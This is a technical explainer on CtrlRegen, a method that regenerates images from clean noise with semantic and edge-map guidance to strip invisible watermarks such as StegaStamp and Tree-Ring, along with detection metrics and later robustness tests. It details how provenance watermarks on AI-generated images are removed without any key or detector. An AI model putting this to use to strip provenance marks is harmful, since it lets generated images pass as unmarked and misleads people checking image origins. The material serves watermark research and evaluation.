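# CtrlRegen: removing robust image watermarks by regenerating the image from clean noise

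## What are invisible image watermarks, and how can regenerating an image remove them?

CtrlRegen is a method for removing invisible watermarks from images by redrawing them with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image step by step. In *Image Watermarks are Removable Using Controllable Regeneration from Clean Noise*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) showed that redrawing a watermarked image from fresh noise can preserve its content while removing most of the watermark. The method almost erased two watermarks, StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, that earlier regeneration attacks had left largely readable.

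An invisible watermark is a signal in an image that people cannot see but a matching detector can read. A company that runs an image generator can mark every picture it produces, so that anyone with the detector can later check a picture's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was made. This only works if the watermark survives both routine changes, such as cropping and recompression, and deliberate attempts to remove it. CtrlRegen attacks this property, which *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li et al., 2025) calls robustness. The paper distinguishes robustness from security, which includes protection against forging a watermark onto a picture that never had one.

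### StegaStamp and Tree-Ring

A post-hoc watermark is added to a finished image, whether a camera or a generator made it. An in-generation watermark is added while a model is producing the image, so only the model's operator can add it.

Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) built StegaStamp, a post-hoc watermark, originally to put web links into printed photographs. It uses two neural networks that are trained together. The encoder takes a picture and a 100-bit message and produces a faint pattern, which it adds to the picture. The decoder is trained to recover the bits from the result. During training, the designers randomly damaged the encoded picture before passing it to the decoder, using the sort of damage that printing and photographing cause, such as tilt, blur, colour shifts, camera noise and JPEG compression. The encoder thus learns patterns that survive the damage, and the decoder learns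 to find them. The training objective also penalises visible changes to the picture.

In tests with six printers and screens and three cameras, StegaStamp's decoder recovered an average of 98.7% of the bits across 1,890 photographs. This robustness comes with lower image quality. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared watermarked photographs with their originals using PSNR, which measures pixel-by-pixel closeness in decibels (higher is closer). StegaStamp scored 28.5, while three other watermarks scored 39 to 42. A gap of 11 decibels means roughly twelve times the squared pixel error, and the researchers could see some blurring in StegaStamp's images.

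Tree-Ring is an in-generation watermark. A diffusion model starts from a grid of random numbers, and *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) puts the signal in that grid before the model generates the picture. The method takes the grid's Fourier transform, which re-expresses it as a sum of waves, and overwrites a disc of low-frequency values with a key made of concentric rings, each with one constant value. It uses rings because rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same after rotation. The ring values come from the same bell curve as ordinary noise, so the altered grid stays close to the model's usual input and the model generates as usual.

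To check an image, the owner runs the generation backwards. The DDIM sampling procedure adds no new randomness, so the owner can approximately recover the starting noise from the image, even without knowing the user's prompt. The detector then averages the difference between the recovered values and the key over the disc, and counts the image as watermarked if the average falls below a threshold. Only someone with the model's parameters can run this check. Tree-Ring carries no message, just a key that is present or absent, and Wen and colleagues left open whether there could be enough distinct keys to give every user one.

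Viewers can't tell that an image carries a Tree-Ring watermark, but the altered noise leads the model to generate a different image than it otherwise would, such as the same astronaut on the same horse in a different arrangement. Researchers call this a semantic watermark because the image's overall structure carries it, rather than small pixel changes. StegaStamp and Tree-Ring images both differ greatly from their unmarked versions, in pixels and in the compressed form on which many generators work, so Liu and colleagues call the two high-perturbation watermarks.

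### How detection is scored

The StegaStamp decoder returns bits for any image, even one without a watermark. A detector therefore needs a threshold for how many bits must match the expected message before it reports a watermark.

Take a 32-bit message. On an unmarked image the decoder is in effect guessing, so each bit matches with probability one half. Guessing gets 23 or more of the 32 bits right 1.003% of the time, and 24 or more right 0.35% of the time. A detector that may wrongly flag at most 1% of unmarked images therefore needs 24 matches, or 75%. The required share falls as messages get longer. With 96 bits, the length that recent tests of StegaStamp use, 60 matches are enough, or 62.5%. (Zhao and colleagues set their bars at 23 and 59, which lets through slightly more than 1%: 1.003% and about 1.6%.)

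Two scores measure how well a watermark survives an attack. Bit accuracy is the share of the message that the decoder reads correctly, where random guessing gets 50%. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of watermarked images that the detector catches when it may wrongly flag 1% of unmarked ones. An attack that cuts StegaStamp's bit accuracy from 100% to 70% ruins the message, but the image is still easily detected because 70% is well above the detection threshold. To defeat detection, an attacker has to push bit accuracy much closer to 50%. Tree-Ring has no bits, so only the second score applies to it.

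A 1% false-positive limit is lenient. A platform that scanned a million unmarked pictures at that rate would wrongly flag 10,000. For this reason, *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 26 attacks on three watermarks, used a limit of 0.1%.

### Regeneration attacks before CtrlRegen

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. It is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An encoder first compresses the image into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers that keeps the visually important content and drops much of the imperceptible detail. The diffusion model works only on latents. During training, it is given latents mixed with varying amounts of random noise and learns to predict the noise so that it can remove it. To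 make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, and a decoder then turns the resulting latent into pixels.

Zhao and colleagues turned this machinery on watermarks in 2023, in work that appeared at the NeurIPS conference the following year. The diffusion version of their attack, which later papers call Regen, has four steps:

1. Encode the watermarked image into its latent, z₀.
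2. Mix in random noise ε, to a level set by the number of noising steps t: zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε.
3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise.
4. Decode the cleaned latent into an image.

The factor αₜ starts near 1 and shrinks as t grows. The attacker needs only the image, not the detector, the key or knowledge of which watermark is in use. The encoder discards part of a faint watermark, and the noise hides most of the rest. The model has learned what ordinary images look like, so it fills the gaps with ordinary image detail. For three watermarks that make small pixel changes, the attacks removed the mark from over 99% of images. Removing StegaStamp required heavy noise, which visibly reduced image quality.

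Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit that binds every possible detector, including ones that nobody has built yet. Let Δ be the most that the watermark moves the image, as straight-line distance between the marked and unmarked versions. Let L be the factor by which the encoder stretches or shrinks that distance, and σ the size of the noise relative to the latent. After the attack, a detector that wrongly flags a share p of unmarked images must miss at least this share of marked ones:

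Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − LΔ/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After noise is added, the marked and unmarked latents follow two overlapping bell curves of width σ whose centres are at most LΔ apart. This overlap limits how well a detector can tell them apart, and no later processing, including denoising, can raise that limit.

One test used 500 photographs with an older watermark called DwtDctSvd, with σ set to 1.16 times Δ and L taken as 1. At a 1% false positive rate, the formula then caps detection at about 7%, and the real detector scored below that. With the same noise and a mark three and a half times as large, the cap rises to about 75%, which is too high to guarantee removal.

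The proof covers marks that change the image by a bounded amount, and it is useful only when the noise is large compared with that bound. For a neural encoder, no useful upper limit on L is known in advance, and a designer could in principle shape a mark so that the encoder amplifies it. A separate theorem covers picture quality, showing that if the model can clean up a noisy version of the unmarked image, it can do nearly as well with the marked one. The removal theorem shows that small marks are removed, but not that large ones survive. Zhao and colleagues were nevertheless hopeful about large marks, and recommended that research and industry move towards semantic watermarks such as Tree-Ring, which had survived their tests almost untouched.

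### Why more noise was not the answer

How much of a picture survives step 2 can be calculated from the noise schedule. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the schedule that Stable Diffusion used in versions up to 2.1, including version 1.5, on which CtrlRegen runs. Over 1,000 steps, the noise variance added at each step, β, rises from 0.00085 to 0.012, with its square root increasing in equal increments. The product of (1 − β) over the first t steps is αₜ, and √αₜ is the fraction of the original latent's amplitude that remains after t steps.

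| Noising steps | Original latent | Added noise | Noise relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 96% | 26% | 0.27 |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 0.57 |
| 500 | 53% | 85% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 99.8% | 15 |

(The percentages do not add up to 100 because it is their squares that sum to one.)

Liu and colleagues ran Regen at seventy steps for their main comparison. At that level, the noise is about a quarter the size of the latent. It can hide a faint watermark, but one that has shifted the latent far still stands out. The denoiser can't distinguish what remains of the watermark from the rest of the picture, so it rebuilds the watermark too.

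At 500 steps, the noise is 1.6 times as strong as the picture. More than half the original amplitude is still present, so Liu and colleagues overstate the loss when they say the latent approaches pure noise, which is their reason for not using more steps with Regen. Still, the finer the detail, the less of it the model can recover, and Regen provides no guidance for filling in what is missing. In Liu and colleagues' sample images, the output grows noisier and more distorted as the steps increase. An attacker using Regen had trouble removing StegaStamp cleanly while keeping the picture usable.

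*WAVES* tried to avoid this with Rinse, which uses several rounds of noising and denoising instead of one heavy round. Liu and colleagues used a version with two rounds of Regen as their second baseline. Each round damages whatever part of the watermark the last one rebuilt, but it also damages the picture again. In the *WAVES* tests on Tree-Ring, repeated rounds sharply reduced detection but also markedly reduced image quality, and two rounds gave the best compromise. Repeated rounds affected StegaStamp only mildly.

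The benchmark also contradicted an earlier favorable result for Tree-Ring. Zhao and colleagues had found that the detector still caught at least 99.8% of Tree-Ring images after 60 noising steps. In *WAVES*, An, Ding and colleagues found that even a single regeneration could significantly harm detection, and concluded that the watermark is not robust to such attacks. Differences between the tests probably explain some of the gap. *WAVES* allowed a tenth as many false alarms, which makes a weakened watermark much harder to detect, and it tried a range of attack strengths, while the earlier test of Tree-Ring reported only one. By early 2024, Tree-Ring's resistance to regeneration was in doubt, and StegaStamp's looked stronger.

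Even in the last row of the table, after all 1,000 steps, about 7% of the original latent remains. Lin and colleagues found that this residue carries the coarsest information in the picture, such as its average brightness, which the model learns to use. Only noise that never contained the image is free of this residue. Zhao and colleagues mentioned that case in an appendix but set it aside as trivial, because when αₜ is zero the output does not depend on the watermarked image, so the picture is certainly lost along with the watermark. CtrlRegen starts from such noise and gives the model the picture's content and outlines separately.

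## How does CtrlRegen rebuild an image from clean noise?

Suppose an attacker has one photograph that carries a StegaStamp watermark. Liu and colleagues write the whole attack as one function:

x̃ = G(z, x, x̂)

Here x is the watermarked photograph, x̂ is a drawing of its edges, z is the diffusion model's starting latent, and x̃ is the new picture. CtrlRegen uses freshly sampled Gaussian noise for z. The photograph never passes through Stable Diffusion's encoder, so z contains no information about the photograph or its watermark.

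On its own, Stable Diffusion would turn this noise into an arbitrary picture. CtrlRegen steers it towards the photograph with two signals computed from that photograph: an embedding, which is a numerical summary of what the photograph shows, and the edge drawing. Both go into the U-Net, the network inside Stable Diffusion that predicts the noise to remove, at every denoising step.

### Semantic control

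The embedding comes from DINOv2-giant, a large vision network trained without human labels. It converts the photograph into long lists of numbers called features. A smaller projection network then translates these into a form that Stable Diffusion's attention layers can use.

Stable Diffusion already has layers for outside guidance, because it has to follow text prompts. These cross-attention layers let each location in the developing picture draw on the parts of the prompt that matter to it. Liu and colleagues borrowed the design of IP-Adapter, an existing add-on for Stable Diffusion, and placed a second attention calculation for the image embedding beside the one for text. The layer's output is the sum of the two:

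Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V + softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d) · V′

The queries Q come from the U-Net's current working version of the picture, with one row per location, and the keys K and values V come from the text prompt. In the first term, QKᵀ measures how well each location matches each element of the prompt. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps these scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to one. Each location then receives the weighted average of the values. The second term repeats the calculation with keys K′ and values V′ made from the photograph's embedding.

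Liu and colleagues leave the text prompt empty in both training and use. An empty prompt still produces keys and values, so the first term doesn't vanish. But those keys and values are the same for every photograph, so only the second term gives the U-Net information about the particular photograph being regenerated.

### Spatial control

The embedding determines roughly what is in the picture, but it conveys layout and fine detail poorly. For these, CtrlRegen uses the Canny edge detector, a 1986 algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness as white lines on a black background.

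A second network reads this map. It follows ControlNet, a design for adding spatial guidance to a diffusion model, and runs alongside the U-Net. Its outputs are added to those of the U-Net's own blocks:

block output = F(zᵢ, embedding, t) + H(x̂ᵢ, t)

F is the original U-Net block, zᵢ is its input, and t is the denoising step. H is the matching part of the spatial network, and x̂ᵢ is the edge map as processed up to that point. The edge map keeps its spatial arrangement throughout, so a line in the top left corner of the photograph affects the top left corner of the new picture. The map has no colour, so the photograph's colours can reach the new picture only through the embedding.

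### Training the two controls

Both controls learn from Stable Diffusion's own training task, which is to predict the noise ε in a noisy latent zₜ:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, c, t)‖²

The loss L is the average squared error of the prediction ε_θ, and c stands for the control signals. When zₜ is mostly noise, it contains little information about the image, so the model can reduce its error by using c. This trains the new parts to pass on useful information about the image.

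Liu and colleagues trained them in two stages, each on eight A100 graphics processors. In the first stage, c is only the embedding, and the second stage adds the edge map.

| Part | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | frozen | frozen |
| DINOv2-giant | frozen | frozen |
| Projection network and image cross-attention | trained | frozen |
| Spatial control network | not yet present | trained |
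| Training data | 10 million images | 118,000 pairs of images and edge maps |

The first set came from two large web collections, LAION-2B and COYO-700M, and the second from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Training uses no watermark detector. The loss rewards the model for using anything in c that helps rebuild the image, and it has no term that penalizes rebuilding a watermark as well.

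### What each control contributes

To see how much the edge map adds, Liu and colleagues regenerated the test images with semantic control alone and then with both controls. They measured PSNR and CLIP-FID against the watermarked originals.

CLIP-FID compares two sets of images. It runs both through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and summarises each set by the average of its features and how they vary together. The score is the distance between the two summaries, so lower is closer and zero means the summaries are identical. Because CLIP-FID compares whole sets, pairing each regenerated image with the wrong original would not change it, but would sharply lower PSNR. A good CLIP-FID therefore shows that the regenerated images resemble the originals as a set, but not that each one matches its source.

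| StegaStamp images | PSNR (higher is closer) | CLIP-FID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic control only | 15.72 | 9.97 |
| Both controls | 19.10 | 5.27 |

The edge map's gain of 3.4 decibels more than halves the squared pixel error. The error is still large. At 19.10 decibels, a typical pixel is off by about 11% of the full brightness range, down from 16% with semantic control alone. The other five watermarks tested show the same pattern, with PSNR between 14.4 and 15.7 for semantic control alone and between 19.0 and 19.5 for both controls. Two automatic ratings of image quality also rose in every case.

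Liu and colleagues did not test the edge map alone, so the ablation can't show how much the embedding adds to the edge map. The ablation also measures only similarity and quality. They did not report whether detectors found more watermarks with one control than with two, which would have shown whether the edge map lets any of the watermark through.

### CtrlRegen+

Starting from pure noise discards everything in the photograph's latent, including detail that an attacker would like to keep. Removing a weak watermark doesn't require discarding that much, so CtrlRegen+ makes the amount of noise adjustable. It encodes the photograph into its latent and mixes in noise for a chosen number of steps, as Regen does, but then denoises with both controls switched on.

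With few noising steps, much of the original latent remains, so the new image stays close to the original and a strong watermark may stay readable. With more steps, the watermark fades and the model has to rebuild more of the image from the control signals. In Liu and colleagues' examples, CtrlRegen+ still produces a clean image with the same content at 500 steps, while Regen's output is badly distorted.

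For one watermark, SSL, adding more noise even improved the quality ratings of CtrlRegen+. SSL leaves visible disturbances in the picture, and Liu and colleagues explain that heavier noise gradually removes them.

CtrlRegen+ differs slightly from CtrlRegen even at its maximum of 1,000 steps, because Stable Diffusion 1.5's usual noise schedule leaves a trace of the original latent. Liu and colleagues tested the two starting points, clean noise and the noised latent, separately.

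### What the attacker needs

Once the two controls are trained, the attack needs only one watermarked image. Like Regen, it requires no key, detector or knowledge of the watermark, which Liu and colleagues call a no-box attack. They contrast it with adversarial attacks, which make small, calculated changes to an image until the detector fails. These can also defeat strong watermarks, but they require knowledge of the watermarking method, access to the generator that applies it, or many queries to the detector, and the attacker has to work out new changes for every image.

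CtrlRegen is also fast. On one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, it took an average of 2.56 seconds per image, against 1.74 seconds for Stable Diffusion to generate an image from text. Liu and colleagues call the 0.82-second difference negligible, though it is about 47% more time. CtrlRegen+ runs only as many denoising steps as it added noising steps, so it is faster when it adds less noise, taking 0.69 seconds at 200 steps and 2.64 at 1,000.

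### Can the control signals carry the mark?

Liu and colleagues give "completely destroying the watermark information" as the reason for starting from clean noise. This is plainly true of the starting latent, but the new picture also depends on the embedding and the edge map, which both come from the watermarked photograph.

The starting noise is independent of the photograph, so any trace of the mark in the new picture must come through the embedding or the edge map. No detector run on the new picture can do better than an ideal detector run on those two signals. Removal is therefore certain if the signals carry no trace of the mark, but starting from clean noise doesn't guarantee it if they carry some. The removal theorem of Zhao and colleagues doesn't cover that case, because its guarantee comes from noise added to the image's latent, and CtrlRegen adds no noise to the embedding or the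 edge map.

Liu and colleagues state that the embedding "preserves only semantic content" and that the edge map brings in no watermark information. They test these assumptions only indirectly, by running watermark detectors on the finished images.

The first is doubtful as a general claim about DINOv2, because its features hold much more than a description of the scene. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) describes a decoder trained to rebuild images from the features of frozen vision networks, including DINOv2. The reconstructions were better than those from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on a measure related to CLIP-FID. A follow-up, *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), also concluded that frozen vision encoders contain low-level detail. *Readout Representation* (2025) includes reconstructions of an image from the features of DINOv2-giant,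 the version CtrlRegen uses.

CtrlRegen may not pass that detail on, because the features still have to go through the projection network and the attention layers. With semantic control alone, the PSNR is below 16, which suggests that most of the fine detail is lost in these steps. A watermark made of faint pixel patterns is probably lost too.

SSL is a harder case because its mark is in the features. In *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) put the message in the features of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. If DINO and DINOv2 respond to similar patterns, some of an SSL mark could enter CtrlRegen's embedding. After CtrlRegen, the detectors still caught 6% of SSL images and 12% of Tree-Ring images, where chance would give 1%. A small leak could explain these results, but so could detectors that raise more false alarms on regenerated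 images in general. Running unmarked images through CtrlRegen and the same detectors would separate the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues report no such run.

*Autoregressive Images Watermarking through Lexical Biasing* (Hui, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. (Yiren Song is also an author of CtrlRegen.) Its watermark is for generators that build a picture from tokens, each an entry in a fixed visual codebook. The watermark makes the generator favour tokens on a secret "green list", and the detector converts the picture back into tokens and counts the green ones. Hui and colleagues report that this watermark resists CtrlRegen. If they ran the version that starts from clean noise, the surviving signal must have come through the controls.

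A watermark could in principle also survive through the edge map. If the watermark influenced where objects stand in a picture, a detector could read it from their arrangement. CtrlRegen is designed to keep that arrangement, so it might copy the watermark along with the outlines. This is an inference from the design rather than a test result.

*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) describes such a watermark. The generator makes several candidate pictures, and a secret key determines which one to release. The watermark consists entirely of this choice, so the method doesn't alter any pixels. In one version, the choice depends on a depth-based description of the picture's layout. After an image editor restyled the pictures as oil paintings, watercolours or pencil sketches, the detector still caught 86% to 94% of those it had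 caught before. Shifting, cropping or flipping the pictures cut this to about 25%, close to what false alarms alone would give at the 20% rate allowed in the tests.

A layout mark would have a fair chance of surviving regeneration guided by an edge map, because the outlines stay in place, as they do in restyling but not in cropping. The main version of the watermark would too, because it uses a fine-tuned DINOv2, which is close to the network that CtrlRegen uses to preserve content. However, this type of mark is hard to detect in a single picture. Yossef and colleagues prove that choosing among N candidates can't raise the detection rate above N times the false positive rate. With the 16 candidates of the layout test, a detector limited to 1% false positives would catch at most 16% of marked pictures when checking them one at a time, so such marks are useful mainly for judging batches of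 pictures from the same source.

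## Which watermarks does it remove, and what happens to the image?

To test CtrlRegen, Liu and colleagues added post-hoc watermarks to 1,000 Flickr photographs and used 1,000 text prompts to generate pictures with in-generation watermarks. They compared three attacks: Regen at 70 noising steps, Rinse with two rounds of Regen, and CtrlRegen from clean noise. The table shows the share of watermarked images that the detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate.

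| Watermark | Before attack | Regen | Rinse | CtrlRegen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Tree-Ring | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| SSL | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| DwtDctSvd | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| RivaGAN | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Stable Signature | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

CtrlRegen and Rinse differ most on StegaStamp. After CtrlRegen, StegaStamp's decoder read 49% of the bits correctly, which is no better than guessing. After Rinse, it still read 77% correctly, above the 62.5% needed to detect a 96-bit message.

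The older attacks already removed most of the four weaker watermarks, and CtrlRegen did at least as well on each. RivaGAN hides its message with a neural network. Stable Signature retrains an image generator's decoder so that every picture it produces carries a fixed message. Oddly, the detector flagged more Stable Signature images after two rounds of Regen than after one, although it read slightly fewer bits correctly. Heavy processing may change how often a detector raises false alarms.

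Liu and colleagues name a seventh watermark, HiDDeN, among those they tested, but their main table has no results for it.

The table compares CtrlRegen at full strength with a version of Regen that adds fairly little noise. With more noise, Regen would also remove StegaStamp but ruin the picture, so Liu and colleagues also compared Regen with CtrlRegen+ over a range of noise levels. On StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, CtrlRegen+ removed more of the watermark and kept the pictures cleaner and closer to the originals. On the weaker watermarks, the two attacks removed about the same amount, and CtrlRegen+ again gave better pictures. The main advance is therefore that the picture is still usable after a strong watermark is removed.

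### How much of the picture survives

Liu and colleagues used four measures of image quality. CLIP-FID and PSNR compare the new pictures with the watermarked ones. Q-Align and LIQE are automatic ratings that look only at the new picture. These are the scores for StegaStamp, with PSNR also converted into a root-mean-square error on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255:

| Attack | CLIP-FID (lower is better) | Q-Align (higher is better) | LIQE (higher is better) | PSNR (higher is closer) | Pixel error |
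|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regen | 6.48 | 3.06 | 3.53 | 22.34 | 19 |
| Rinse | 10.73 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 21.31 | 22 |
| CtrlRegen | 5.27 | 3.62 | 3.77 | 19.10 | 28 |

For all six watermarks, CtrlRegen scores best on CLIP-FID, Q-Align and LIQE, and worst on PSNR. Its CLIP-FID lead over Regen is small for the four weaker watermarks, at most 0.42 points.

Most of the pixel error comes from changes to the picture itself rather than from removing the watermark. If CtrlRegen had returned the exact unmarked photographs, the PSNR would have been near 28.5 decibels, the value that Zhao and colleagues measured between StegaStamp images and their originals. The squared error would then have been about a ninth of what it is at 19.1 decibels.

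Liu and colleagues reply that a low PSNR doesn't necessarily mean visible damage. They raised Regen to 360 steps, where the noise is about as strong as the picture, so that both attacks had similar PSNR. In their examples, Regen's pictures are visibly distorted, while CtrlRegen's look clean and match the originals well. Their point is fair, because PSNR penalises a slight shift in a texture as heavily as an ugly smear. However, the comparison uses a few example images, all watermarked with StegaStamp, and it doesn't show that CtrlRegen preserves the details that matter to a viewer.

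The other scores can't show whether a face has changed either. Q-Align and LIQE don't use the original image, so a flawless portrait of a slightly different person would score just as well. CLIP-FID compares whole sets of pictures. Only PSNR compares each picture with its own source, and it doesn't distinguish a changed face from a shifted leaf. Liu and colleagues did not test whether faces stay recognisable or lettering stays readable, and they report no study with human viewers. They say the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, may limit how consistent the pictures are.

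In *MarkCleaner*, Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found altered facial features, blurred textures, colour casts and small geometric shifts in the output of generation-based attacks, a group that includes CtrlRegen+. They propose a rival removal method, so they have a stake in the comparison.

Their measurements are more favorable to CtrlRegen+ than that description. Its PSNR was 21.5 decibels, but rose to 28.5 after software aligned each output with its original. Much of the pixel error may therefore come from slightly displaced content rather than wrong content. The aligned score is rough, though, because alignment lowered the scores of four of the eight attacks tested, which it shouldn't do if it works properly. Alignment also moves pixels to improve the match, so it could hide a small change to the shape of a mouth or a letter.

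### Watermarks that survived CtrlRegen+

Kong and colleagues tested CtrlRegen+ on twelve watermarks, using images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Detection fell to 11% or less for five of them: Tree-Ring, DwtDct, SSL, Stable Signature and a newer post-hoc watermark called WOFA. The table shows Tree-Ring and the seven watermarks that stayed above 11%, with two simple image edits for comparison. All figures are detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

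| Watermark | No attack | Strong JPEG compression | Shift by 20 pixels | CtrlRegen+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 0.943 | 0.083 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| StegaStamp | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.255 | 0.197 |
| HSTR | 1.0 | 0.980 | 0.087 | 0.437 |
| VINE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.013 | 0.833 |
| RingID | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.013 | 0.980 |
| Gaussian Shading | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.027 | 1.0 |
| T2SMark | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.000 | 1.0 |
| HSQR | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.057 | 1.0 |

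Tree-Ring's near-total loss is weak evidence of CtrlRegen+'s effectiveness in particular, because JPEG compression alone cut Tree-Ring's detection to 8% in this test. StegaStamp's result is stronger evidence, since compression did not reduce its detection.

Most of the survivors are semantic watermarks like Tree-Ring, so being semantic doesn't decide the outcome. They differ from Tree-Ring in how they write the signal:

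- RingID keeps Tree-Ring's rings but redesigns them so that a detector can tell many keys apart.
- HSQR replaces the rings with a pattern like a QR code and preserves a symmetry of the Fourier transform that Tree-Ring breaks. (HSTR preserves the same symmetry but keeps the rings, and did much worse.)
- Gaussian Shading makes each message bit decide which part of the bell curve the starting noise comes from, and fills the whole grid with copies of the message.
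- T2SMark also stores message bits in the starting noise, with better handling of keys and more varied pictures.
- VINE is a post-hoc watermark that draws on a pretrained image generator, and its designers built it to withstand AI-based editing.

VINE's result is weaker than its detection rate suggests, because its decoder read only 67% of the bits correctly. That is enough to show that a mark was present, but not to read the message reliably. Gaussian Shading's decoder read 99.9% of the bits correctly.

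Some watermarks in the starting noise survive, plausibly because a generated image's latent depends strongly on the noise it started from, as Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *MARKNULL*. An attack that keeps part of that latent therefore keeps part of the signal. Gaussian Shading also repeats its message many times, so its detector can piece the message together from badly damaged copies.

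A watermark that survives CtrlRegen+ may still fail against other attacks. Shifting the image by 20 pixels made every watermark in the table harder to detect than CtrlRegen+ did, except StegaStamp, for which the two results were close. Tree-Ring was almost undetectable after both. These detectors look for the signal in a fixed position, and CtrlRegen+ uses an edge map to keep outlines in place, which probably helps preserve the watermark as well as the picture.

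#### How much noise did the test use?

Kong and colleagues set the attacks to give comparable image quality. FID scores, the older measure on which CLIP-FID builds, were close, ranging from 131 to 146. But PSNR ranged from 13 to 33 decibels, so some attacks changed the original image much more than others. A more destructive setting of CtrlRegen+ might have removed more.

The starting point is also unclear. The main text names CtrlRegen+, which starts from a partly noised latent of the watermarked image, but the appendix describes "clean-noise initialization", which is how plain CtrlRegen starts. The difference matters because, from clean noise, the watermark could reach the output only through the two control signals.

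The results fit a partly noised latent better than clean noise. The detector still caught 20% of StegaStamp images and read 60% of their bits correctly, compared with 1% and 49% when Liu and colleagues started from clean noise. Gaussian Shading's message also survived with 99.9% of its bits intact, which is unlikely if it came through the two control signals alone. However, each image took 2.7 seconds, about as long as Liu and colleagues' full-length runs on a different graphics card, which suggests a high noise level.

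CtrlRegen+ at its maximum of 1,000 steps would fit both the appendix and the timing, because it starts from almost pure noise but keeps about 7% of the original latent's amplitude. It is unknown whether that 7% could preserve Gaussian Shading. The more important question is whether the mark survives regeneration from truly clean noise, which running plain CtrlRegen on Gaussian Shading would answer. This remains open because Liu and colleagues did not test Gaussian Shading.

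### Watermarks for generators that use tokens

Autoregressive generators build pictures from tokens instead of removing noise, and their watermarks make "green" tokens more common than the rest, called "red".

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, tested CtrlRegen+ on four such marks, with 100 pictures from each generator. They used a strength of 0.3, which by the usual convention means 300 of 1,000 noising steps and leaves about 77% of the original latent's amplitude. They also used Stable Diffusion 2.1, whereas Liu and colleagues trained the controls for version 1.5. The results therefore apply to a fairly gentle CtrlRegen+ and don't show whether the marks would survive regeneration from clean noise.

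After regeneration, the detector missed two of the four watermarks in most images. It detected WMAR in 22% of images and IndexMark in 36%. WMAR's green list changes with the preceding tokens, so one altered token can also change whether the next one counts as green. IndexMark sorts the codebook into pairs of similar tokens and replaces each red token with its green partner. Regeneration can easily undo that replacement if it changes a token to a similar one.

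ClusterMark instead gives similar tokens the same colour, so swapping one for another doesn't damage the watermark. Its detection rate was 80%. Müller and Lukovnikov also helped design ClusterMark, but the result is consistent with how the watermark works.

BitMark survived in every picture. It watermarks images from Infinity, a generator that chooses individual bits rather than whole tokens, by favouring the bit pairs 01 and 10. A large picture contains so many bits that even a small excess of these pairs is very unlikely to arise by chance. CtrlRegen+ weakened the signal, raising the probability of seeing so many favoured pairs by chance in a typical picture to about 10⁻²¹, compared with 10⁻⁶⁸ after Rinse and 10⁻²³³ after Regen. But detection at a 1% false positive rate only requires this probability to be below 10⁻².

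On the other three watermarks, CtrlRegen+ removed somewhat more than Regen at 60 steps. Three rounds of Rinse removed far more, leaving detection at 2% to 29%, but damaged the image more visibly. At this strength, the controls helped preserve the image more than they helped remove the watermark.

#### The Lexical Bias watermark

Hui and colleagues present their Lexical Bias watermark as resistant to CtrlRegen. Unlike WMAR, it uses the same green list throughout a picture. They tested three versions. The post-hoc version replaces red tokens in a finished picture with the nearest green ones. The hard version forbids red tokens during generation, and the soft version only makes green ones more likely. These are the detection rates after CtrlRegen, at 1% false positives:

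| Generator | Post-hoc | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| VQ-GAN | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| VAR | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The claim holds for RAR, holds partly for VQ-GAN, and does not hold for VAR. VAR describes an image at several scales, and the watermark is in the finest one. Hui and colleagues explain that this scale holds mostly fine detail, which CtrlRegen suppresses while keeping the overall content.

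Even on RAR, the watermark's survival depends on a strong bias. The RAR figures in the table are for a green list containing a tenth of the codebook. When Hui and colleagues enlarged the list to a fifth of the codebook, detection of the hard version fell from 80% to 43%, and at half the codebook it was 6%. A shorter list gives a stronger signal but lowers image quality, because the generator has fewer tokens to work with.

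The best figure in the table is also uncertain. Hui and colleagues report 0.85 for the post-hoc version on RAR in their main results, but 0.24 in their appendix for what appears to be the same setting. The RAR figures for the hard and soft versions are the same in both places.

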